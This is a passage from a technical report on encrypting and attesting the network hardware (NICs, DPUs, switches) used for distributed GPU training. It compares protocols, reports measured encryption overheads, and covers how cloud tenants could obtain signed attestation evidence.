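| IPsec in the NIC | NICs and the software that sets them up | Servers and NICs | Both servers and both NICs |
| PSP in the NIC | The same, with a device key in the receiving NIC | Servers and NICs | Both servers and both NICs |
| UET-TSS in the NIC | NICs in the same group | Servers and NICs | Both servers and all NICs in the group |
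| Encryption in a confidential virtual machine | The two virtual machines | The two virtual machines | Both processors and the virtual machines' software |
| Encryption inside the GPU | The two GPUs | Nowhere | Nothing, if software outside the GPU can't get the keys |

A NIC that encrypts traffic stays in the trusted computing base, because it handles the plaintext before encrypting it. For most operators, trusting the NIC instead of the switches is still a good exchange, because NVIDIA publishes reference values for the ConnectX-8's firmware, while its InfiniBand and Ethernet switches have no documented signed evidence about their chips' firmware.

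A DPU is a less attractive place to encrypt. If its Linux system sets up the keys or handles packets before encryption, that system becomes part of the TCB too, and the BlueField-3's SPDM report doesn't cover it. In a forum post, *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, a user who had configured IPsec in the card's hardware reported that RDMA was slower and that unencrypted messages were still visible on the card's Arm processors. Another user had reported the same problem earlier. The card may have encrypted the messages after that point, before sending them out. To check, an operator could copy packets at a switch and look for readable RDMA headers.

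### What PCIe encryption and TDISP add

When the NIC encrypts the traffic, the gradients reach it as plaintext over PCIe, the connection between a server's processors, GPUs and cards. PCIe link encryption protects the gradients on that connection from someone who attaches equipment to the wires. The NIC still decrypts everything it receives over PCIe, so link encryption alone doesn't protect against altered firmware on the card.

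A second reason to encrypt this link is that some versions of the ConnectX-8 have a port for attaching GPUs or storage drives, according to NVIDIA's user manual. Without link encryption, a compromised card of this kind might see other traffic to and from those devices as well as the data meant for the network.

A confidential virtual machine normally keeps devices out of its protected memory. It copies data to an unprotected area called a bounce buffer, encrypting it first if it needs to stay secret, and the device reads it there. TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, lets the virtual machine admit a device instead. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine.) The process is roughly this:

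1. The virtual machine checks the card's certificates and measurements over SPDM.
2. The card locks the settings for the part of it that the virtual machine will use.
3. The virtual machine checks those settings and accepts the card.
4. The processor lets the card read and write the virtual machine's protected memory over an encrypted PCIe link.

TDISP takes the server's operating system out of the path but adds the NIC to the trusted computing base. An owner who already encrypts everything inside the virtual machine doesn't need TDISP for secrecy. Its main benefit is speed, because it could let the NIC take data directly from a protected GPU.

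On the systems tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a GPU in confidential mode can't yet send data directly to the network card because NVIDIA blocks GPUDirect RDMA in that mode. Data for a GPU in another server has to pass through both servers' CPUs instead. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to remove this detour once both the GPU and the network card support it.

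### What NICs support at 400 and 800 gigabits

The ConnectX-8 runs at up to 800 gigabits per second on InfiniBand, or as two 400-gigabit ports on Ethernet. NVIDIA's documents don't quite agree on its encryption:

| NVIDIA document | Encryption it lists |
|---|---|
| User manual for the ConnectX-8 | IPsec and PSP, with MACsec's standard number (IEEE 802.1AE) in a list of Ethernet standards |
| User manual for the version that follows the Open Compute Project's card format | IPsec, MACsec and PSP |
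| Datasheet of July 2025 | IPsec, MACsec and PSP |

All three protocols are therefore probably available, but a buyer who needs MACsec should check the exact part number. In its slides for Hot Chips (2025), a chip design conference, NVIDIA promises "line rate network encryption", meaning encryption that doesn't slow the card down. The slides don't specify the protocol or packet size, or whether the claim covers RDMA traffic. Buyers should check PSP support especially carefully, because another Netdev presentation lists a Linux proposal that covers only TCP, the ordinary internet transport protocol.

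MACsec, IPsec and PSP cannot encrypt native InfiniBand traffic. MACsec works on Ethernet frames, and IPsec and PSP work on IP packets, but InfiniBand's RDMA packets normally use neither format. NVIDIA presents the lack of encryption as a choice, since encrypting every byte can reduce speed. It relies on InfiniBand's access keys instead.

Based on the documented evidence, operators can't encrypt InfiniBand data in the NIC. They have to encrypt it in the server before it reaches the NIC, attest the switches as far as possible, or use Ethernet. sRDMA would add encryption to InfiniBand, but it is a research proposal from 2020.

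NVIDIA makes a broader claim for its newer Vera Rubin racks. Its DOCA software for network cards can encrypt traffic end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Either Ethernet or InfiniBand can connect the racks, and a customer should ask NVIDIA whether the claim holds for both.

### Measured costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured training on eight B200 GPUs in one server with confidential mode on and then off. All the traffic between GPUs went over NVLink, which the GPUs encrypt in hardware. Training took 11% to 24% longer with confidential mode on, and they attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication. The arithmetic inside the GPUs was no slower.

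They also timed AllReduce alone on four of these GPUs. It ran at 156 gigabytes per second with encryption and 185 without. They report a 10% loss, but these figures give 16%. Small writes from one GPU to another slowed much more, from 3.7 microseconds to 14.5 with encryption.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found far higher overheads in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA had not released the drivers they needed to test several GPUs together, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. In tests on a single GPU, training times with these programs were within 16% of those with NVIDIA's system for image models, and within about 1% on average for language models.

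| Hardware | Model | Message size | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 GPUs, NVLink encryption in hardware | 41 billion parameters, two-byte numbers | Not reported | 13% |
| The same | The same model, one-byte numbers | Not reported | 24% |
| The same | About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Not reported | 11% |
| 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | Average of six models | Default setting | 8.68 times as long |
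| The same | GPT-2-XL | 44 MB | 41.6 times as long |
| The same | GPT-2-XL | 430 MB | 3.03 times as long |
| 2 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL | 430 MB | 1.62 times as long |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each piece of input. The first three rows come from Asad and Grunseid, and the rest from Lee and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues explain why message size matters so much. In their version of AllReduce, n GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the gradients around it in 2(n − 1) steps. At each step, every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If the training software splits the gradients into k separate exchanges, the number of operations per GPU is:

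`operations = 4 × k × (n − 1)`

Training GPT-2-XL takes 142 exchanges per update by default, which requires 1,704 operations on each of four GPUs, or 3,976 on each of eight. The data each GPU encrypts grows only from 1.5 to 1.75 times the size of the gradients, because the pieces get smaller. Yet the slowdown rose from 41.6 to 81.8 times. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from starting each operation, and sending fewer, larger messages reduces it.

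Increasing the message size from 430 to 861 MB made each transfer take about two thirds longer, because the GPUs could no longer calculate all the parts of the authentication tag in parallel.

The B200 results are a better guide to NVIDIA's current hardware. The GPT-2-XL test also used a batch of one example per GPU, which left so little computation per update that any communication delay looked large. But neither paper measured training with encrypted traffic between servers, which is the traffic these switches carry.

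Some of Asad and Grunseid's other figures suggest how slow the detour through the CPU might be. The encrypted path between a CPU and one GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit NIC can send. In the example from the start, a model with 100 billion parameters and each copy spread over 64 GPUs, each GPU would have to send about 6.25 gigabytes per update. That takes an eighth of a second at the NIC's full speed and five eighths over the encrypted path. The CPU would also have to encrypt the data for the network. One core encrypted at most 13.9 gigabytes per second, so a 400-gigabit card would need about four cores to encrypt what it sends.

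Encryption in the NIC should add much less overhead. If it adds 40 bytes to a packet with 4,096 bytes of data, it uses about 1% more bandwidth. Independent measurements of a training run with IPsec or PSP on 400-gigabit or 800-gigabit NICs are hard to find. Google Cloud reports that PSP, combined with a method that avoids copying data, tripled throughput for one-megabyte messages, but that figure is for TCP and doesn't isolate the overhead of encryption.

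### Switches that add up gradients

SHARP, NVIDIA's system for adding up gradients inside switches, conflicts with encryption between servers. The switch would receive only ciphertexts, and adding two AES-GCM ciphertexts doesn't produce the encrypted sum.

An operator who turns on encryption and turns off SHARP could nearly double the traffic that each machine sends, a much larger overhead than the encryption itself adds. With SHARP, the switches add the gradients, so each machine sends its gradients once and receives the total once. In the earlier example of 1,000 machines with a 200-gigabyte payload, each machine would send 200 gigabytes per update instead of almost 400.

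*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), which describes a similar research system, considers three ways out. The operator could leave training traffic unencrypted, since in-network addition makes training so much faster. The switches could decrypt the data, add it and encrypt the result, but this needs extra hardware and puts the switches back in the TCB. Or the servers could use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In the Paillier system, for example, multiplying two ciphertexts gives the encrypted sum:

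`E(x) × E(y) = E(x + y)`

The paper leaves this idea for later work, and the idea has serious drawbacks. At a common key size, Paillier turns each number into 4,096 bits, 256 times the size of a two-byte gradient, unless the sender packs many numbers together. Paillier also doesn't stop a switch from changing the result, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a number and add it to the encrypted total.

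The same conflict arises inside a rack. When NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs run in confidential mode, NVIDIA blocks an NVLink switch feature that copies data to several GPUs at once. StorageReview reports that confidential mode in the Vera Rubin rack covers the whole NVLink network, with "every bus encrypted in transit". But Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that each NVLink 6 switch tray can also perform 14.4 trillion calculations per second on data passing through it. If these calculations work in confidential mode, the switch chip presumably decrypts the data first. A customer should ask NVIDIA whether they do and, if so, attest the switch chip as well as the GPUs.

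One compromise is to sum gradients over NVLink inside each rack, where the operator can attest the switches, and encrypt only what leaves the rack.

### What a switch can still learn or do

A compromised switch can still see which NICs communicate, when, and how much they send. If it carries all the traffic of one copy of a model and counts 400 gigabytes sent per update, an attacker who assumes two-byte gradients and many copies can estimate that the model has 100 billion parameters. The gaps between bursts of traffic show how long each update takes, and a long transfer to storage is probably a checkpoint. Sending dummy data would hide these patterns but would take up bandwidth that training needs.

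The switch can also stop or slow the run by dropping packets. It can't quietly leave some gradients out, because the receiver waits for missing packets and the sender resends them. If the switch alters a packet, the tag check fails and the receiver treats the packet as lost.

Encryption can't protect congestion marks from tampering, because switches must be able to set them in the outer IP header to tell NICs to slow down or use another path. A compromised switch could mark packets when there is no congestion, and the operator might mistake the attack for an ordinary overload.

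Mistakes with counters could weaken encryption's protection against the switch. If a NIC restarts its counter after a reset but keeps the old key, it repeats nonces, so NICs should get new keys after every reset. The Netdev presentation on PSP warns that adjusting a clock could also cause nonces to repeat. An operator can test replay protection by capturing a packet and sending it again.

### Who hands out the keys?

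Whoever distributes the keys can read the traffic or let someone else read it. In Ultra Ethernet, a trusted service creates each job and decides which network endpoints belong to it, according to SemiAnalysis, and jobs can include encrypted groups. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to add their own server to a customer's job, much as a compromised subnet manager can add one to an InfiniBand partition. Encryption would not protect the traffic from that server, because the server would have a valid key.

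The key service can require a fresh SPDM attestation report from each NIC and withhold the key unless the firmware matches an approved release. Asad and Grunseid describe a similar rule for NVIDIA's GPUs, which release their session keys only after attestation succeeds. The operator also needs to attest the key service's host and replace a group's key whenever a member leaves or fails a check.

These measures protect an operator against intruders, but a customer who doesn't trust the operator can't rely on a key service the operator runs. The customer's own confidential virtual machines would instead have to check each other's attestation reports and agree on keys directly. On the Blackwell systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, such a customer would also have to send all traffic between servers by the slow route through the CPU.

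## Can a cloud tenant obtain the evidence?

A cloud tenant who has a signed report from a NIC can check it without the operator's help, because anyone can download NVIDIA's reference files with an ordinary web request, as an IETF wiki page shows.

Getting the report is harder because, in the methods NVIDIA documents for its network devices, the request goes through an account and a network that the operator normally controls.

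### From the chip to an outside verifier

Suppose a verifier wants signed measurements from a BlueField-3. It contacts the card's BMC through Redfish, a web interface for managing hardware from DMTF, the body behind SPDM. According to NVIDIA, the exchange works like this:

1. The verifier logs in and asks which components can attest. The BMC lists two: the PSC, and the eRoT that protects the BMC.
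2. It downloads the certificate chain of the component it wants to check.
3. It sends a nonce and a list of measurements.
4. The BMC requests those measurements from the chip over SPDM.
5. The verifier checks from time to time whether the BMC has finished, then collects the signed result.

In step 4, the BMC may send the chip several requests. DMTF requires the BMC to include the nonce and ask for a signature in the last one. If a compromised BMC used a different nonce, the signature wouldn't match the verifier's nonce.

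Switches that run NVOS offer a second way to obtain the evidence, through NVIDIA's configuration interface, NVUE. According to NVIDIA, the BMC on the GB200 NVLink tray provides only the eRoTs' measurements, while NVUE also provides the TPM quote.

| Step | Credentials | Who chooses the nonce | Where the interface sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device to BMC, over SPDM | No password | The BMC passes on the client's nonce | Wiring inside the machine |
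| BlueField BMC to client, over Redfish | BMC account (NVIDIA's examples use root) | The client | Management network |
| NVLink tray's BMC to client, over Redfish | Redfish account | The client | The BMC's own management port |
| NVLink tray's NVOS to client, over NVUE | NVOS account | The client, or the BMC if the client leaves it out of an SPDM request | Two management ports on the tray's processor |
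| InfiniBand switch's NVOS to client, over NVUE | NVOS account (NVIDIA's examples use admin) | The client | The switch's management address |

The operator normally creates all these accounts and runs the management network. Similarly, the documentation for OpenConfig's attestz, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, defines the attestation service as the switch owner's internal infrastructure.

A tenant whose operator agrees to run these commands should insist on a long nonce. In NVIDIA's example for an InfiniBand switch, the nonce is "12", one byte with only 256 possible values. A dishonest operator could collect 256 quotes from a clean switch, compromise it, and later return whichever quote matched the tenant's request. NVOS accepts nonces of up to 512 bits, so the tenant can easily prevent this. HPE's server BMC accepts requests with no nonce, and the resulting report could be of any age.

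The InfiniBand switch can also upload its evidence directly to a server that the tenant runs, but an administrator still has to start the upload.

### Why tenants don't get an account

NVIDIA's *Overview* describes NICo (NCX Infra Controller), open-source software that a cloud can use to rent whole servers to different tenants. NICo manages the passwords for the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs). It also disables the connection between a rented server and its BMC and blocks access over the network, so even a tenant with root access to the server can't reach the BMC.

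This restriction is sensible because someone with full control of a BMC could install firmware that stays on the machine for the next tenant, which is the kind of tampering attestation should detect.

NICo can collect the evidence itself, because the Redfish requests that NVIDIA lists for it include requests for certificates and signed measurements. It already gives tenants access to one BMC function, the server's text console, through a service that first checks that they are currently renting the machine.

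The same design would work for attesting NICs and DPUs. A tenant would send a nonce to the service, which would check the rental, query the BMC and return the signed reply. The tenant would never see a BMC password, and the operator could limit how often each tenant asks.

### Direct queries, relayed evidence and signed verdicts

In a direct query, the tenant contacts the device itself. If the operator relays the evidence instead, the tenant sends the operator a nonce and gets back the device's signed report and certificates. The tenant checks the same signature in both cases.

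The operator has to relay the exact SPDM request as well as the reply, because the signature covers both. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the company's remote attestation service has expected both since October 2024.

A tenant loses very little security by having the operator relay its request to the device. The operator can refuse to query the device, or query a healthy one instead, but an operator that runs the network could also block or redirect a direct query. The tenant should therefore care more about getting the original signed report than about querying the device directly.

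A signed verdict requires more trust, because somebody else appraises the evidence and the tenant may never see the measurements. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes a remote attestation service that compares evidence with reference values and issues signed tokens. The cloud operator can also issue the verdict, as Google Cloud does for its confidential computing customers, using reference values and an appraisal policy that it manages. Those customers can instead use a service from Intel, which an Intel executive quoted by Google Cloud calls "operator independent attestation".

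| Arrangement | Whom the tenant has to trust | What a dishonest operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct query | The manufacturer, for the hardware, certificates and reference values | Block the query or send it to another device |
| Relayed evidence | The manufacturer, for the same things | Refuse to ask, or ask another device |
| Verdict from a third party | The manufacturer and the third party | Withhold evidence, or submit another device's |
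| Verdict from the operator | The manufacturer and the operator | Invent the result |

The meaning of a verdict also depends on the verifier's policy, which can change. Until December 2024, NVIDIA's service could pass a device even if the certificate behind its reference file was on hold, a status that NVIDIA uses for pre-release drivers. The service now rejects such devices unless the client's request allows them.

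An operator's verdict may rest on little evidence. NICo, for example, can attest rented servers when they join the cloud and after each tenant leaves, but according to NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation*, it takes the expected values from an early report that the operator assumes came from an uncompromised machine. NVIDIA's example log comes from a Dell server with secure boot turned off. If an operator approved all the registers in that log, servers of the same type would pass only as long as secure boot stayed off. Operators can also approve every machine automatically, though NVIDIA warns that this doesn't enforce any particular values.

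This check doesn't cover DPUs, which NVIDIA says lack a TPM. Its verdict would also predate the tenant's rental, and could be months old by the end of a long training run.

A useful verdict would include the tenant's nonce, the device's identity, the date of the evidence, and the version of the policy and reference values, so that the tenant could at least ask what "pass" meant.

### NVLink switches inside a rented server

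NVIDIA documents one case where a tenant can query switches directly. Some servers contain eight Hopper GPUs and four NVLink switch chips, and NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* requires the operator to assign all twelve to one tenant. The tenant runs NVIDIA's verifier inside a confidential virtual machine.

The verifier counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is set up for confidential computing. It then collects and appraises their evidence. Finally, it checks that the devices are connected in the expected configuration, according to the tool's PyPI page. Google Cloud's API has an attestation type for this combination of eight GPUs and four switches.

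This works because the tenant is the only one using the switches, and their evidence reaches the tenant's virtual machine without going through a management account. In a GB200 rack, by contrast, the NVLink switches sit in separate trays that may serve several tenants, and their documented interfaces are on the management ports.

The tools don't extend to the rest of the network either. NVIDIA's attestation software kit has settings only for GPUs and NVLink switches, not for NICs or DPUs. It can read evidence from a file, which would suit relayed reports. NVIDIA's release history for its remote attestation service, up to August 2025, also mentions only GPUs and NVLink switches.

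### What tenants could learn from a shared switch

A tenant who rents a whole server may be the only user of its NICs, though the leaf switch probably serves other tenants too. The switch's boot quote contains nothing about those tenants, but evidence that reveals more about the switch's behaviour, such as its configuration or forwarding tables, could show which other tenants are connected and where their servers are.

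Even a boot quote reveals something about the network's layout. The switch's certificate includes its serial number, so two tenants who compare certificates can tell whether they share a switch. Someone who rented servers around the data centre for an hour each could gradually map which servers connect to which leaf switches. An attacker could use that map to get a server next to a chosen victim.

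The operator could issue each tenant a separate certificate without the serial number. But if the switch signs every quote with the same key, tenants can compare the public keys instead. A different attestation key for each tenant would fix this, though the operator would have many more keys to manage.

Measurements also show which software release a switch runs, and so which known flaws a hostile tenant could try to exploit. The operator could update all its switches before sharing measurements, or let an auditor check the raw evidence and tell tenants only whether it passed.

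Many tenants could also overload a switch's security chip (TPM). If the TPM takes half a second to sign a quote, it can produce at most 120 a minute, too few for 500 tenants who each want one every minute. Requests could interfere with each other too. NVOS puts the quote in a file with a fixed name, so one tenant's quote might overwrite another's before anyone collects it. The nonce would reveal the mix-up, but the tenant whose quote was overwritten would have to ask again.

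An operator could avoid this by combining the tenants' nonces into one:

`combined nonce = H(nonce A || nonce B)`

With the toy hash from the kernel example, if tenant A sends 214 and tenant B sends 630, then 31 × 214 + 17 × 630 + 7 = 17,351, so the combined nonce is 351. The switch signs one quote for 351. The operator gives the quote to both tenants and tells A that the other number was 630. A repeats the calculation, gets 351, and knows the quote is newer than its own nonce.

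To serve more tenants, the operator can arrange the nonces in a tree of hashes, like the one in a transparency log. With 512 tenants, each would need nine extra hashes to check that the quote includes its nonce. The switch needs no changes, but tenants have to wait while the operator collects a batch of nonces.

### Is the attested switch on the tenant's path?

If the operator relays a valid, fresh quote from a switch with approved software, the tenant learns that such a switch exists and that the operator can reach it. But that switch might be in a storeroom while the tenant's gradients pass through a different one.

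A topology record is one possible remedy. Google has something similar for the inside of a machine. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, a signed policy lists the unique identity, expected firmware and physical location of each root of trust in a machine. Google generates a new policy whenever the intended hardware or software changes, for example after a repair, and revokes the old one.

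An operator could sign a comparable record for the network, listing the serial numbers of the devices at both ends of each cable. Oracle's topology file already holds similar information for its InfiniBand fabrics. But the record is only as reliable as the operator who writes it, so it helps the operator's own security team much more than it helps a tenant who doesn't trust the operator. An auditor could also inspect the cables and sign the record. In NVIDIA's standard block of 1,152 GPUs, the auditor would have to check at least 1,152 connections for the back-end NICs, plus those between switches, and the record may go out of date at the next repair.

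Link-level identity would give the tenant better evidence. The NIC and the leaf switch could each prove their identity with a certificate, agree on a key and encrypt the traffic between them with MACsec. If the certificate the switch used on the link contained the same serial number as its attestation certificate, the tenant would know the attested switch was at the other end. Another device on the cable could forward the traffic but couldn't read it.

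Several things stand in the way:

- In the usual method for admitting devices to an Ethernet network (IEEE 802.1X), the NIC's side checks the certificate of a central authentication server. It doesn't learn which switch it is connected to.
- The link has to end in a device that the tenant trusts. In a cloud that uses NICo, the operator installs the DPU's operating system and firmware, so a tenant would have to attest the DPU first.
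- MACsec doesn't work on native InfiniBand.
- The tenant's NICs can identify only the leaf switches next to them. A packet that crosses five switches in Meta's network passes through three that neither NIC can identify this way.

The leaf switches could identify their neighbours and report them to the tenant in a signed statement. The tenant would then rely on software that runs on the leaf switch after boot, and a boot quote doesn't cover that software.

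Switches also spread traffic over many routes, so attesting one path is not enough. If two leaf switches connect through 16 spine switches, the tenant needs evidence from all 18. When a link fails, the traffic may move to other links.

For this reason, it may be more practical to attest the whole fabric. If every switch in the data centre passes, the tenant doesn't need to know which ones carried its packets, only that the list of switches is complete. An auditor can check that by comparing the serial numbers in the quotes with the equipment in the racks. This is easier than tracing every cable, though it wouldn't find a device hidden on a cable unless the links were encrypted.

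### What cloud providers document

Google describes the most complete system, but only for its own use. Before sending work to a machine, Google's scheduler sends nonces to all the machine's roots of trust, which may include one that covers a SmartNIC (a programmable network card). The BMC only forwards the messages. A machine that fails gets no customer jobs, and an automated system tries to reinstall its software. Google's description, from May 2024, doesn't mention any way for customers to obtain the attestation reports.

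Google's experience also suggests that tenants would need help interpreting failures. Most failed attestations at Google come from bugs in software updates, not from attacks. A tenant who stopped a training run at every mismatch would probably often stop it for harmless reasons.

Google offers customers narrower evidence. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the measurements describe the virtual hardware and software of a confidential virtual machine. They are useful for checking the environment a customer's program runs in, but they don't identify the firmware on the physical NIC or on a leaf switch.

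"Not found" and "open" have the same meanings here as in the earlier comparisons.

| Cloud | NICs and DPUs | NVLink switches inside a server | Switches between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Internal attestation documented, customer access not found | Attestation type documented for four switches with eight Hopper GPUs | Open |
| A cloud that uses NVIDIA's NICo | The operator's controller can collect signed measurements, tenant access open | Open | Open |
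| Microsoft Azure | Open | Open | Open |
| Amazon Web Services | Open | Open | Open |
| Oracle | Open | Open | Open |
| CoreWeave | Open | Open | Open |

A provider with an "open" entry may still offer relevant controls. Oracle, for instance, has described in detail how it separates customers on InfiniBand, but Oracle runs those controls, and that doesn't settle whether a customer can get signed evidence of them.

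A customer of any of these clouds can ask the provider three questions before signing a contract. Will it return the original signed measurements of every NIC and DPU in the rented servers, for a nonce the customer chooses? Will it do the same for every switch that could carry the customer's traffic, or have an auditor do so? How does it show that the measured devices are the ones in use? If the provider offers only a verdict about the virtual machine or the GPUs, the customer has no evidence about the network.
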